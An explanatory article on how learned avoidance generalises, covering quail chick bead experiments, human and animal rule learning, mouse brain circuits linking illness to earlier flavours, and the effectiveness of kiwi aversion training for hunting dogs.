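If a chick refuses green beads, hesitates over yellowish-green ones and pecks freely at yellow ones, its responses form a *generalisation gradient*. A flatter gradient means a broader lesson. After only one bitter peck, the quail chicks' gradient for colour became flatter over a day.

Time didn't have the same effect on lessons about shape. In *Predisposed Visual Memory of Shapes in Quail Chicks* (Sakai, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2000), some chicks pecked at a harmless green triangle and, four minutes later, at a bitter green ball. Among those that then avoided the ball, 8 of 24 still pecked at the triangle after 15 minutes, 7 of 23 after an hour and 11 of 21 after a day. If anything, the lesson became narrower, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

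Forgetting details doesn't have to widen a lesson either. In the BaconREM model, old memories of a place lose some of their features, which leaves the simulated animal less sure where it is and less afraid even in the original box. The quail chicks, by contrast, kept avoiding green and began avoiding yellow as well.

Earlier experience can narrow a lesson, and one harmless encounter is sometimes enough. Chicks that met only a bitter ball generally avoided both the ball and a triangle a day later. If they had met a harmless triangle first, about half of those that learned to avoid the ball would still peck at the triangle. But chicks that pecked at a harmless ball and then a bitter triangle went on to avoid both.

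Those chicks could probably see the difference. In a separate test without a bitter taste, chicks that had grown bored with a ball pecked eagerly at a triangle. Sakai and colleagues offer several explanations for why the chicks still avoided both shapes, when the same amount of evidence had narrowed the other lesson. A triangle may be harder to remember because, unlike a ball, it doesn't look the same from every side. Chicks may also like triangles more, or be less inclined to connect them with avoidance.

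After longer training with a dangerous cue and a safe one, an animal can respond most strongly to a cue that has never hurt it. This is called *peak shift*. For example, in a row of increasingly spiky shapes, if shape 3 brings a shock and shape 4 is safe, the animal may respond most strongly to shape 2. One explanation is that the animal generalizes both danger and safety to similar shapes. Shape 2 is less similar to the safe shape than shape 3 is, so safety reduces the response to it less.

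| | Shape 2 | Shape 3 (shock) | Shape 4 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger spreading from shape 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Safety spreading from shape 4 | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how shape 2 can become the most frightening. It is close to the shape that brings shocks and further from the safe one.

### Mistaken identity or spreading value

Peak shift can also help show whether someone avoids a harmless look-alike because they mistake it for the original or despite telling the two apart. Confusion alone does not explain why they would avoid a look-alike on one side of the original more than one on the other.

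*Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, by Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, studied avoidance in people. Volunteers saw flower-like shapes, some of which were likely to bring a painful shock unless the volunteer pressed an escape button. Every five presses added an extra shock at the end of the block. Occasionally a look-alike appeared, which never brought a shock. Norbury and colleagues had measured how well each of the 26 volunteers could see differences between these shapes, and made the look-alikes just different enough for that person to tell them apart 75% of the time. Another 482 people played online for money, with look-alikes based on average eyesight.

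In the shock group, people avoided the look-alikes about a quarter as often as the dangerous shapes, as you would expect if they simply mistook look-alikes for dangerous shapes a quarter of the time. But averages can hide the lopsided pattern, so Norbury and colleagues fitted models to each person's choices. In both groups, the best model included both confusion between shapes and the spread of value from one shape to its neighbours. Bad outcomes spread much further than safe ones. On the model's scale, the average width was 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for their absence, with a similar gap in the online group.

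In the online group, people who generalised more widely from bad outcomes also reported more anxiety and intrusive thoughts. Generalisation from safe outcomes showed no such relationship. People who overgeneralise danger may therefore need something other than more reminders of what is safe, although a correlation can't show whether wide generalisation causes anxiety.

These results all came from many trials, and most of the spread appeared to settle after the first two blocks. The spread may look different after one shock.

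It is less clear how the strength of a punishment affects how widely the lesson spreads. Worse harm makes smaller risks worth avoiding, so a stronger punishment should widen avoidance. Yet Norbury and colleagues found no relationship between the current a person received and how often that person avoided look-alikes. With only 26 people, they could have missed a modest relationship, and comparing people who received different currents is weaker evidence than changing the current for the same person. In chicks, a weaker bitter coating shortens how long the lesson lasts. According to Gibbs, chicks trained with a diluted coating mostly remember which bead to avoid for about half an hour, then peck at both colours equally. Experimenters who test at only one time can easily confuse this with a change in how widely the lesson spreads.

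### Fear that follows meaning

A lesson can spread by category as well as by appearance. In experiments by Joseph Dunsmoor and his colleagues, people saw pictures of many different animals and tools, and shocks followed some of the pictures from one of the two categories. People came to expect shocks after new pictures from that category, even though members of a category can look as different as an elephant and a spider.

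Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy reported in 2014 that fear also spread more readily from typical members of a category to unusual ones than from unusual members to typical ones. For example, a bad experience with a sparrow would be more likely to make someone wary of penguins than the reverse. These experiments also used repeated shocks, but they show why testing only for similarity in colour or size can badly underestimate how widely people apply a lesson. A person burned by a stove could become nervous of irons and hair straighteners, and a test with other round black objects would not detect that fear.

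### Rules and shared features

A lesson that spreads within a category such as animals may still be spreading through resemblance, because animals share some features with one another. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (Maes, De Filippo and colleagues, 2015) used a puzzle in which resemblance gives the wrong answer.

A rat might learn that pressing a lever brings water while a buzzer sounds, and also while a light flashes, but not while both are on. With a second pair of signals, pressing the lever brings water only while both are on. Both cases follow a single rule, which is that a pair of signals has the opposite outcome to either signal alone.

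After 27 days of this, the rats also learned about two new signals, always presented separately. Both signals meant water for half of the rats and no water for the other half. The rats then got the two signals together for the first time. A rat that generalises by shared features should respond to the pair as it does to each signal alone, and a rat that has grasped the rule should do the opposite. All the rats generalised by shared features. Maes and colleagues gave people a similar task, pressing a space bar to earn gold coins, and about half of the people followed the rule.

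In the second experiment, pigeons pecked to the left or right of a screen depending on which Chinese characters they saw. People who couldn't read Chinese did the same task with a keyboard.

| Learners | Number tested | Number who followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 24 | 0 |
| People, in the version modelled on the rats' task | 48 | 26 |
| Pigeons | 6 | 0 |
| People, in the version modelled on the pigeons' task | 25 | 16 |

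The pigeons agreed with the rule on only 6% to 38% of the new items. Random pecking would have matched it on half, so the birds weren't guessing. Every bird had also scored below half in its first session with the reversed puzzle, as though it had learned something like "two characters, go right". People found the second puzzle easier than the first.

Rats and pigeons may still be able to use rules. Maes and colleagues point out that other researchers have found rats generalising simple rules about the order of sounds, and that an opposites rule is hard even for people. People who have mastered such a puzzle fall back on shared features when they have to do something else at the same time. The animals also saw only one complete example of each pattern, whereas the human volunteers had a lifetime of experience with opposites. In other experiments, pigeons have learned the concepts "same" and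 "different" only after a great many examples.

The rewards were water, grain, coins and smiling faces, and even the people had dozens of trials, so the experiments provide little evidence about what anyone learns from one punishment. They do show that people and animals can learn to solve the same kind of puzzle and then make opposite predictions about the next case.

### Biases that chicks hatch with

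The adults' bias towards rules could come from school, language or any other experience. Researchers can turn to chicks again to study a bias that doesn't come from experience.

Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, hatched domestic chicks in the dark and then showed each one a moving coloured circle for a day. Chicks *imprint* on such objects, becoming attached to them as they would to their mother. The next day each chick could choose between its own circle and circles of other colours. An unbiased model based on Shepard's theory predicts that a chick will like its own colour best and other colours less the more they differ from it. Since the difference between red and yellow is the same in both directions, preference should fall off as steeply from red towards yellow as from yellow towards red.

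Chicks imprinted on red preferred their own circle more strongly the more the alternative differed from it in colour, except at the yellow end, where the preference dipped. They also preferred a slightly different red to the one they had grown up with. Chicks imprinted on yellow showed no clear preference for their own circle over most other colours, and their preference barely changed with the alternative's colour, even though both groups had been equally interested in their circles during imprinting.

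Wang and colleagues then tested chicks that had never seen any colour. Given red and yellow, these chicks spent about 65% of their choosing time near red. They also slightly favoured blue over green. A simple model shows how such preferences can produce lopsided gradients. It starts with the chick's inborn liking for each colour. With every moment of exposure, it multiplies the liking for the imprinted colour and the colours closest to it by slightly more than one. Because the inborn liking for red is stronger, a chick that sees red soon prefers it. A chick that sees yellow first has to overcome its liking for red, and passes through a stage where all the colours are about equally attractive. After five days of exposure, chicks imprinted on yellow preferred yellow, as the model predicted.

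Wang and colleagues argue that red is a good signal of a hen, even though a wild hen is mostly brown, because a good signal has to be common on hens and rare elsewhere. Suppose a chick sees red in 20% of its glimpses of a hen and brown in the other 80%, while 1% of other objects are red and 40% are brown. If one object in twenty is a hen, a red object has about a 51% chance of being one and a brown object only about 10%. Measurements of soil, leaves and flowers confirm that red is rare in nature. But this is an explanation after the fact, and it would be more convincing if it had correctly predicted a preference nobody had yet measured. Wang and colleagues suggest that chicks should prefer red to brown, which would be such a preference.

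The gradients may also reflect what a chick likes as much as how it generalises. A chick imprinted on yellow that walks over to a red circle may know that it isn't the same circle and simply like red. A preference for following red also needn't apply to food. Before any training, the quail chicks in the bead experiments pecked at green and yellow far more readily than at red and blue, although they were a different species under different lighting.

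### Using meaning to ignore coincidences

A person with some knowledge of the world can use it to decide which connections aren't worth learning. Suppose the cat burns herself on a lid while a neighbour is practising the trumpet, and she also gets a headache. Two causes and two effects make four possible connections, but only those between the lid and the burn and between the trumpet and the headache are real.

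In computer simulations of this problem, learners that recorded every connection did worse as the chains of cause and effect grew longer, because a false connection at one step led to more at the next. These learners also came to favor familiar combinations too strongly. Learners that ignored the false connections did about as well as learners that saw only one cause at a time.

To find out whether people use meaning as a filter, the researchers who ran these simulations had 100 people play a game about robots. In each round, a player chose two parts for a "builder" robot, which then produced a second robot. Each of the builder's parts determined one part of the new robot, and the player earned a reward for each part that matched a target. In one group the connections were intuitive, so the builder's head determined the new robot's head. In the other group they crossed categories, so the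 builder's head might determine the new robot's arms.

Over 72 rounds of training, the first group relied more on the real connections relative to the false ones than the second group did. The first group's earnings also differed less between common and rare targets. These results fit the simulations, in which false connections mainly help with recurring combinations.

The groups did about equally well on combinations the players had never seen, where the filter should have helped most. The researchers suspect the game was too simple. They ran the models that best described 46 of the players through 1,080 rounds, and the models with a weak filter did worse on new combinations. People might show the same difference with that much practice. Someone with only one burn and one trumpet to learn from would have to rely on what they already knew about stoves.

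## Brain recordings of how illness is linked to an earlier meal

Between eating bad food and becoming ill, a mouse may groom itself, cross its cage a dozen times and smell several other animals. Its brain has to connect the illness with a flavour it tasted half an hour or even several hours earlier. Most research on credit assignment in the brain has dealt with delays of a few seconds. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan points out in The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain* that something has to link events across the longer delay.

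Earlier work had traced two routes through the brain. Taste signals travel from the mouth to the insular cortex and then to the basolateral amygdala. Illness signals travel from the gut to the parabrachial nucleus, in the hindbrain. Cells there called CGRP neurons, named after a small protein they make, relay the signals to the central amygdala and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. The two routes come close together in the amygdala, but the signals arrive there at different times.

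### A new drink and a familiar one

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice grape Kool-Aid sweetened with saccharin. Half of the mice had drunk only water in earlier sessions, so the flavour was new to them. The others had drunk the Kool-Aid on each of the four previous days. Thirty minutes after drinking, the mice received an injection of either lithium chloride, which made them ill, or harmless salt water, making four groups of eight. Two days later they could choose between Kool-Aid and plain water. Mice that had been ill after the new flavour avoided it, while those that had been ill after the familiar flavour still preferred it to water.

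Four safe drinks are good evidence that a flavour is harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one flavour in ten is poisonous, a poisonous drink causes illness 80% of the time, and a mouse falls ill after 1% of safe drinks. If a mouse falls ill after its first taste of a flavour, the probability that the flavour is poisonous is about 90%. If it has already drunk the flavour four times without harm, the probability is only about 1.5%. It can therefore make sense for a mouse to rule out familiar flavours before looking for the cause of its illness, although this will mislead it if its usual food has gone bad without changing flavour.

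Zimmerman and colleagues looked for where the brain responds differently to new and familiar flavours by counting neurons containing FOS, a protein that neurons tend to make when they have been active. They had to kill a mouse to count these cells, so they used separate groups of 24 mice for the drinking, the illness and the later test. All the mice had the same drink, which was new to some and familiar to others, so differences between these two sets of mice came from their past experience with it.

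During drinking, the new flavour activated the amygdala and sensory areas such as the insular cortex more than the familiar flavour did. The largest difference in the opposite direction was in the lateral septum, which responded more to the familiar flavour. During the illness half an hour later, the amygdala was still more active in mice that had drunk the new flavour, and it was more active again when they tasted that flavour two days later. The difference was especially clear in the central amygdala, where the illness signals arrive.

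### Three possible bridges

These results suggested where the flavour and the illness meet but not how. Zimmerman and colleagues considered three possibilities:

- **Persistence:** neurons that respond to the flavour keep firing until the illness begins.
- **Reactivation:** those neurons go quiet, and the illness signal makes them fire again.
- **Recruitment:** the illness signal activates other neurons, which later become part of the brain's response to the flavour.

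To decide between them, the researchers had to follow the same neurons from the drink to the later test. They implanted probes in the central amygdala of eight mice and recorded 1,104 signals, each from a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons that the probes could not separate. The mice drank equal amounts of an unfamiliar Kool-Aid from one spout and water from another. They were then moved to a different box, so that the sights and smells of the drinking box couldn't activate the flavour neurons.

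After 30 minutes, the researchers imitated illness by switching on the CGRP neurons with light, a technique called *optogenetics*. They had given these cells a light-sensitive protein, and they sent light into the brain through a thin fibre in three-second bursts over 45 minutes.

While the mice drank, 34% of the neurons responded more to the new flavour than to water, and 11% responded more to water. In a separate experiment with cherry Kool-Aid, only 17% responded to the flavour once it had become familiar.

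Almost all the neurons, including the flavour neurons, fired less after the drinking ended, which counts against persistent firing. When the light came on, the flavour neurons fired strongly again, while the water neurons and those with no preference changed little. The firing followed each burst of light closely, so it was probably a direct response to the CGRP neurons rather than to a gradual change in how the mouse felt.

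The next day, the researchers recorded the same neurons as the mice drank again. The 10% of flavour neurons that had responded most to the artificial illness now responded more strongly to the flavour, while the rest had changed little. The researchers found no relationship between other neurons' responses to the illness signal and whether they began responding to the flavour, though there should have been one if recruitment were the explanation.

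They also trained a computer program to tell from the neurons' activity whether a mouse was drinking the flavour, drinking water or doing neither. The program misclassified four of 720 moments left out of its training. During the artificial illness, it repeatedly classified the activity as drinking the flavour, and rarely as drinking water, although the mouse had nothing to drink. The same happened in four other mice that received lithium chloride instead of light.

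A weakness of the recordings is that they compared the new flavour with water rather than with a familiar flavour. In a commentary on the study, Carter (2025) writes that neurons for familiar flavours stayed inactive during illness, but the evidence for this is indirect. It comes from FOS counts, which showed that CGRP stimulation activated more of the central amygdala after a new flavour than after a familiar one.

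Those counts also make it less likely that the flavour neurons are simply the cells with the strongest connections from the CGRP neurons. If they were, illness would activate them whatever the mouse had drunk, and the mouse's history with the flavour should have made no difference to the counts. Recording from mice that had drunk both a new and a familiar flavour would test this more directly.

### Switching parts of the circuit on and off

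Zimmerman and colleagues also intervened in the circuit to test whether learning depends on it.

| Intervention | Mice | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating CGRP neurons 30 minutes after drinking, with no lithium | 6 per group | Aversion to a new flavour, but not to a familiar one |
| Stimulating only the CGRP fibres in the central amygdala, with no lithium | 6 per group | Strong aversion to a new flavour |
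| Inhibiting those fibres during illness from lithium | 11, and 9 controls | Weaker aversion |
| Killing CGRP neurons before the experiment | 6, and 7 controls | Weaker aversion |
| Activating the lateral septum during drinking | 18, and 12 controls | Learning blocked |

The two stimulation experiments show that activating the CGRP neurons, or their fibres to the central amygdala, can replace lithium. The stimulation also reactivated the flavour neurons in both experiments.

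The evidence is more mixed on whether the path to the central amygdala is necessary. It contributes, but mice with inhibited fibres still learned some aversion, so it doesn't seem strictly necessary. One likely reason is that CGRP neurons also project to other regions. Chen, Campos and colleagues (2018), in *Parabrachial CGRP neurons establish and sustain aversive taste memories*, produced a strong aversion by stimulating CGRP fibres in the bed nucleus. Incomplete inhibition may also explain the remaining aversion.

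Killing the CGRP neurons had a clearer effect on the recordings. In four mice treated this way, lithium no longer reactivated the flavour neurons more than other neurons. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the selective reactivation requires CGRP activity. The reason these mice learned less is harder to determine, because they lacked CGRP neurons both while drinking and while ill.

Some CGRP neurons respond to food rather than illness. In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025) recorded from these neurons in mice that drank a liquid food and then received lithium to make them ill. Some neurons responded within seconds of the first licks and others responded to the illness. Only 4% of the neurons responded to both.

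Jarvie and colleagues then silenced the CGRP neurons only while mice drank a new sweetened solution, not during the illness that followed. After two such sessions, these mice had a stronger preference for the solution than control mice. They had drunk about as much as the controls in the first session, so the silencing had not simply put them off the taste. The killed neurons may therefore have mattered during both drinking and illness. The experiment that inhibited fibres only during illness better isolates the illness signal, and its effect was partial.

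The lateral septum experiment concerns why mice don't learn to avoid familiar flavours after illness. This region responded most strongly to the familiar drink. When the researchers activated it with a drug, mice treated a new flavour much as they would a familiar one, and the illness activated the central amygdala less. This shows that septum activity is sufficient to prevent the learning, but not that mice need it to ignore familiar flavours. Testing that would require silencing the septum and seeing whether a familiar flavour became aversive. The mice received the drug 45 minutes before drinking, so it may also have still been working when they fell ill.

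None of these interventions isolates the effect of reactivation. That would require silencing only the neurons that had responded to the flavour, and only during the illness, then testing whether the mouse still learned to avoid the flavour. When the study appeared, Zimmerman told The Transmitter that his team was working on the causal link between reactivation and aversion.

### What lasts for half an hour

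If the flavour neurons stop firing before the illness signal arrives, something has to distinguish them from their neighbours when it does. Researchers call this an *eligibility trace*, a temporary change that an event leaves in the cells involved, allowing a later outcome to alter them.

Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that the trace is biochemical. They measured the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A (PKA) in the central amygdala of 13 mice. PKA activity rose sharply when the mice drank a new flavour, but barely changed when they drank the same flavour on the next two days. PKA activates CREB, a protein that switches genes on and can make a neuron more excitable. Neurons that had just responded to a new flavour might then be easier for the CGRP neurons to activate.

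This would explain both the delay and the preference for new flavours, but the rise in PKA activity lasted only tens of seconds. The researchers presume that its later effects, through CREB, last much longer. Carter lists the experiments still missing, including tests of whether blocking PKA reduces reactivation and whether the neurons stay excitable for as long as mice can learn.

CREB may help to store a taste aversion after the brain has connected the flavour with the illness, rather than help to make that connection. Lamprecht, Hazvi and Dudai found in 1997 that CREB in the amygdala is necessary for long-term memory of a taste aversion but not for short-term memory. If CREB were needed to make the connection, losing it should weaken both kinds of memory.

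A longer-lasting change occurs in the insular cortex. *Intrinsic Excitability in Layer IV–VI Anterior Insula to Basolateral Amygdala Projection Neurons* reports that cells sending taste signals to the amygdala were more excitable one hour after an animal first tasted saccharin, but not four hours after. The increase was absent once saccharin had become familiar. It would outlast a 30-minute delay between taste and illness, but not the longest delays over which animals learn.

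Another candidate is acetylcholine, a *neuromodulator* (a chemical that changes how strongly neurons respond to other signals). In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found that parabrachial neurons release acetylcholine into the central amygdala when a mouse drinks a new solution and again when it becomes ill. These neurons overlap with the CGRP neurons.

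In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine activated many central amygdala neurons and made them respond more to glutamate, the chemical that CGRP neurons use to excite them. Fleming and colleagues describe this boost as lasting long enough to support learning the aversion. They also used gene editing to reduce acetylcholine signalling and optogenetics to control the neurons that release acetylcholine. Both methods indicated that acetylcholine helps mice learn the aversion. Without the signal, the central amygdala did not change as it usually does with learning.

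This complements reactivation, which happens when the illness arrives. Acetylcholine could help explain why neurons in the central amygdala are ready to respond. It may also explain why Jarvie and colleagues could prevent learning by silencing CGRP neurons during the drink, since silencing them may have stopped some of the acetylcholine release.

Acetylcholine acts on many neurons in the area, so it probably can't mark the flavour neurons by itself. It may make the whole area more responsive while PKA, or something like it, marks the cells that have just been active, but nobody has tested that combination. Acetylcholine could account for the preference for new flavours only if familiar ones cause less of it to be released. *Histaminergic Modulation of Cholinergic Release from the Nucleus Basalis Magnocellularis* reports that they do in the insular cortex, but the acetylcholine there comes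 from a different source.

### Novelty as a filter on blame

The central amygdala's response to a new flavour can fade within days if the flavour isn't followed by illness. Zimmerman and colleagues let seven mice drink cherry Kool-Aid on three days without making them ill. By the third day, fewer neurons responded to it, the neurons that had first responded did so less, and the overall pattern of activity had become more like the pattern for water. Illness after a new flavour prevented this fading, but in mice without CGRP neurons, the flavour neurons responded less at the next tasting.

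Mice are therefore less likely to link an illness to a familiar flavour, partly because that flavour leaves little for the illness to reactivate. Some of the attention models described earlier also favour new cues, but these experiments show where in the brain this preference could operate and suggest that it takes effect while the mouse is drinking, before the illness begins. Zimmerman and colleagues describe the tendency of illness to reactivate recent flavours as a built-in prior. The circuit may well be inborn, but each mouse's experience determines which flavours are new to it.

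The mice encountered no new light or sound before becoming ill, so the experiments don't explain why rats associate illness with tastes rather than lights. The circuit may also differ in primates. Some studies suggest that in primates, illness signals pass through the thalamus and insula before they reach the amygdala.

Reactivation also does not determine how many other flavours an animal will avoid. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wu, Ramos, Katz and Turrigiano in which adjustments to connections in the insular cortex helped narrow a general aversion to tastes to a single taste over hours or days. The quail chicks showed the opposite pattern, as their avoidance of a bitter green bead spread to yellow ones over a day.

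A meal with two new flavours is harder to explain. If a mouse drinks grape and then cherry, and both are new, each should leave a trace, and an illness might reactivate both. Zimmerman and colleagues leave open how specific the reactivation is to one flavour. A trace that fades with time would favour the more recent drink, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that an acid weakened rats' aversion to sugar more when the rats drank the acid closer to the illness. But fading alone doesn't explain why the acid would weaken the aversion to sugar at all. The two traces would also have to compete, perhaps for a limited number of neurons.

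With enough practice, mice can learn to tell two flavours apart by their effects on the gut. The Brighter Side of News' *UCSF study reveals how digestion helps the brain learn to love coffee* describes an experiment by James Grove, Zachary Knight and colleagues in which licking one flavour sent glucose into a mouse's stomach and licking another sent water. Over six days, the glucose flavour's share of the licks rose from about 35% to 81%. Those mice could compare what followed each flavour, but a mouse that falls ill once after drinking both cannot. Researchers could record from that mouse's flavour neurons during the illness, then offer it each flavour separately to see whether it avoids the one whose neurons were reactivated more strongly.

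## Field trials with dogs and wild predators

Hunters in New Zealand use dogs to catch feral pigs, deer and goats, often in forests where kiwi live. According to Save the Kiwi's *Kiwi Avoidance Training for dogs*, these flightless birds lack the breastplate and chest muscles that protect other birds' organs, so even a gentle nudge from a dog can crush one. Jones (2006), in *Assessing the effectiveness of a Department of Conservation procedure*, cites a case in which one dog killed about 500 kiwi in six weeks, roughly half of the local population. A hunting dog therefore needs to learn to leave every kiwi alone while still chasing pigs.

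New Zealand's Department of Conservation has tried to teach dogs to avoid kiwi since 1997 with *kiwi aversion training*. The dog wears an electric collar and walks with its owner past a stuffed kiwi or a thawed kiwi carcass. When the dog sniffs either one, a trainer gives it a shock lasting 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The dog could associate the shock with the bird, the smell, the track, the collar or its owner. A dog that associates it with the track will leave kiwi alone there but remain just as dangerous to them elsewhere.

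### Retests with the training props

Dale, Statham and colleagues followed hunting dogs through the training in *The acquisition and maintenance of dogs’ aversion responses to kiwi (Apteryx spp.)* (2013). Of 65 dogs in their first session, 59 showed interest in the props before training, five were indifferent and one was already wary. Afterwards, all 65 avoided the props, 52 of them strongly.

A month later, 15 of these dogs met the same props without wearing collars, seven of them at the original site and eight at a new site in the forest. All 15 still avoided the props. Dale and colleagues also tested a separate group of 55 dogs a year after their first session, and 48 of them avoided the props. (One sentence in the paper says that all 55 did, but its table and abstract give 48.)

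The test after a month is good evidence that the dogs weren't just afraid of the collar. The evidence that the site didn't matter is weaker. Dale and colleagues found no significant difference between dogs tested at old and new sites, but if the sites really differed by as much as they did in this small sample, the test had only about an 8% chance of detecting it (a statistical power of 0.08). All eight dogs at the new site avoided the props, which is more informative, although this would happen about one time in twenty even if only 69% of trained dogs avoided them.

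Some dogs may well have learned to fear the place where they were shocked rather than the props. Trainers walked most of the dogs past the props a second time and gave another shock to any that touched them. Other dogs refused to return to the training area. Dale and colleagues counted this as avoidance of the props, but a dog that feared the area would also refuse. Because some dogs received a second shock, the results also don't show what a dog learns from just one.

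Dale, Podlesnik and Elliffe (2017), in *Evaluation of an aversion-based program designed to reduce predation of native birds*, analysed 1,647 kiwi aversion training sessions with 1,156 dogs. According to the abstract, all the dogs avoided the props after their first session, which the paper describes as a single conditioning trial. However, Predator Free NZ's *Study evaluates kiwi aversion training for dogs* quotes more detailed figures from the body of the paper, which show that about 93% of dogs avoided the props after that session (60% strongly and 33% moderately) and 7% were indifferent.

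The effect faded in many dogs. At the start of their second session, usually at least a year later, 69% avoided the props and 26% showed interest. Avoidance was 88% at the third session, 86% at the fourth and 100% at the fifth, but by then trainers had retrained any dog that had failed. Only 491 of the sessions were repeats, so most of the dogs never came back, and those that did may have had unusually careful owners.

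The 69% in the larger analysis is well below the 87% in the 2013 study. The dogs in the 2013 study wore collars at their one-year test, which may have reminded them of the shock. Some dogs in the larger analysis had gone two or three years between sessions. Dogs may also have met live kiwi between sessions without getting a shock.

### The place or the bird

Jones designed an experiment to separate a fear of kiwi from a fear of the training site or of dead animals in general. Thirteen dogs from a city pound took turns on a long retractable lead near an artificial burrow. A radio-controlled car brought out either food or a stuffed rabbit, ferret, possum or kiwi, with a similar carcass lying nearby. Twelve dogs touched every kind of animal. Each of these dogs then received one shock for touching the kiwi props in a kennel yard, away from the burrow. Back at the burrow, a dog that had learned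 specifically about kiwi should touch everything except the kiwi.

The next day, Jones found that six of the 12 dogs touched the kiwi again, on average as quickly as before. Two more touched it when it appeared a second time. Another dog lay in the shade throughout the test, then followed a researcher to the burrow and brushed against the stuffed kiwi while climbing in. Two dogs avoided the possum as well as the kiwi, and may have lost interest in a burrow that rarely had food. Only one dog, Dumas, behaved roughly as the trainers would have hoped. He ran to the burrow, slowly came within about 30 centimetres of the kiwi carcass, then repeatedly tried to pull away.

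In earlier pilot work, Jones gave dogs the shock at the burrow itself. About 95% of them then avoided the burrow whatever was there, even food. Most sat for the full seven minutes where the handler had released them. The shock was evidently strong enough to change their behaviour, but the dogs had learned to avoid a place.

The main experiment may underestimate what dogs learn in a forest, because its dogs had reasons to trust the burrow. They had found food there several times and had touched the kiwi there without harm. The lead also pulled them gently towards the burrow. A dog could reasonably conclude that kiwi are dangerous in the kennel yard but safe at the burrow, much as a latent-cause model would predict. By contrast, the dogs in the 2013 study were later tested on forest walks much like the one where they had been shocked.

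### From stuffed kiwi to live birds

A dog that avoids one stuffed kiwi wherever it finds it may not avoid a different stuffed kiwi. Hobbs (2018), in *Comparative importance of training stimuli in avian aversion training*, gave 13 previously trained dogs two minutes each with a kiwi carcass, a stuffed kiwi, kiwi feathers, kiwi droppings and an empty cage. The props were in wire cages under a gazebo, and the owners stayed out of sight. Ten of the dogs investigated at least one kiwi prop, and none seemed afraid of the props. Nine of the 13 trained dogs (69%) investigated the carcass, compared with 14 of 19 untrained pets (74%).

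Training may still have made some difference. The trained dogs were significantly slower to approach the items than the untrained pets, but they showed no clear sign of hesitating more over the kiwi props than over the empty cage. They also spent less time investigating each item, an average of 5.7 seconds compared with 11.3, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Hobbs didn't know the dogs' full training histories, and some dogs may have met one of the two stuffed kiwi before, because it was a regular training prop.

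Researchers have avoided testing trained dogs on live kiwi for ethical reasons, but they can use chickens instead. Dale, Podlesnik and Elliffe (2013), in *Can models be used successfully to mimic the real thing*, randomly assigned 84 dogs to seven groups. Five groups each trained with a different chicken prop: a dead chicken, a stuffed one, droppings, nesting material or a wooden cut-out. A sixth group trained with all five props, and the seventh with a live chicken. A month later, every dog met a live chicken at a new site with new handlers. Most of the dogs did not extend their avoidance from the props to the live bird.

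Hobbs reports that dogs trained with a live chicken showed more avoidance than those trained with props. The dogs in the live-chicken group had changed sites and handlers too, so those changes can't explain why the other groups did worse. The more likely reason is that the props didn't seem much like a chicken to the dogs.

| Training | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwi props on a forest track | Same props a month later, at the old site or a new one | 15 of 15 dogs avoided them |
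| Kiwi props on a forest track | Kiwi props a year later | 48 of 55 avoided them |
| Kiwi props in a kennel yard | Same props at a burrow the next day | 6 of 12 touched them at the first test |
| Kiwi props, details varied | A mixed set of caged kiwi props | 10 of 13 investigated at least one |
| Chicken props | A live chicken a month later | Most dogs did not avoid it |

These results are compatible if what dogs learn is specific to the objects they sniffed and the kind of setting they sniffed them in. Dogs that met the same props on another forest walk kept away, while those that met different props under a gazebo mostly investigated them. The burrow experiment suggests that the setting matters too, because half of its dogs touched the same props that had brought the shock.

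A dog can't know that a stuffed bird represents a live one. Trainers often freeze and thaw the same carcass for years, according to Hobbs. It probably doesn't smell much like a live kiwi, and it doesn't move like one. People recognize both the stuffed bird and the carcass as kiwi because they know what the props represent.

The dogs that Hobbs tested might instead have forgotten their training, or never learned much from it. A better test would be to train dogs on one stuffed kiwi, then show half of them the same one and the other half a different one, at the same site and after the same delay.

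Experiments with live prey have been more successful, though they usually took more than one shock. In a 1999 study described by Jones, William Andelt and colleagues shocked five captive coyotes that killed lambs, each when it chased a lamb and came within a few metres. After two to five shocks, the coyotes kept away from lambs for more than four months. In a 2001 study, 17 dogs needed an average of 2.59 shocks each to learn to avoid live sheep. These animals were shocked while chasing real prey, so their training was much closer to the situation in which they would later have to hold back.

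Some current advice on kiwi avoidance training could help dogs learn a broader lesson. Hobbs recommends using several conspicuous props, such as different stuffed kiwi. If the props and places vary enough, "kiwi" becomes one of the few things the shocks have in common. In *Kiwi avoidance training for dogs*, the Department of Conservation tells owners to reinforce the message when their dog shows interest in any other bird. An owner who hunts pigs loses little if the dog ignores every bird in the forest. The Otago Daily Times reports in *Not averse to saving kiwi* that a trainer and engineering students are building a model that imitates a kiwi's walk.

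None of these experiments measured whether training reduces kiwi deaths. Save the Kiwi warns that training does not make a dog "kiwi-proof" and recommends refresher sessions after six, 12 or 24 months. It prefers that owners keep pet dogs out of kiwi areas.

### Toad baits for crocodiles

Jones suggested making dogs ill after they ate something that tasted and smelled strongly of kiwi, since animals readily associate tastes with illness. Carl Gustavson, John Garcia and their colleagues had tried a similar method on captive coyotes in 1974, feeding them a sheep-flavoured meal and then injecting them with lithium chloride to make them ill. The coyotes stopped killing sheep. But other trials have found that predators may eat less of their prey and still kill just as many. That is a serious drawback for protecting kiwi, because dogs often crush them without eating them.

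The method suits cane toads better, because most predators they kill have tried to eat one. People brought these toads to Australia in 1935 to control pests, and the toads have since spread across the tropical north. Their poison can kill a predator within minutes, so a crocodile that eats an adult toad usually dies before it can learn to avoid them. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) reports that some populations of freshwater crocodiles have fallen by more than 70%.

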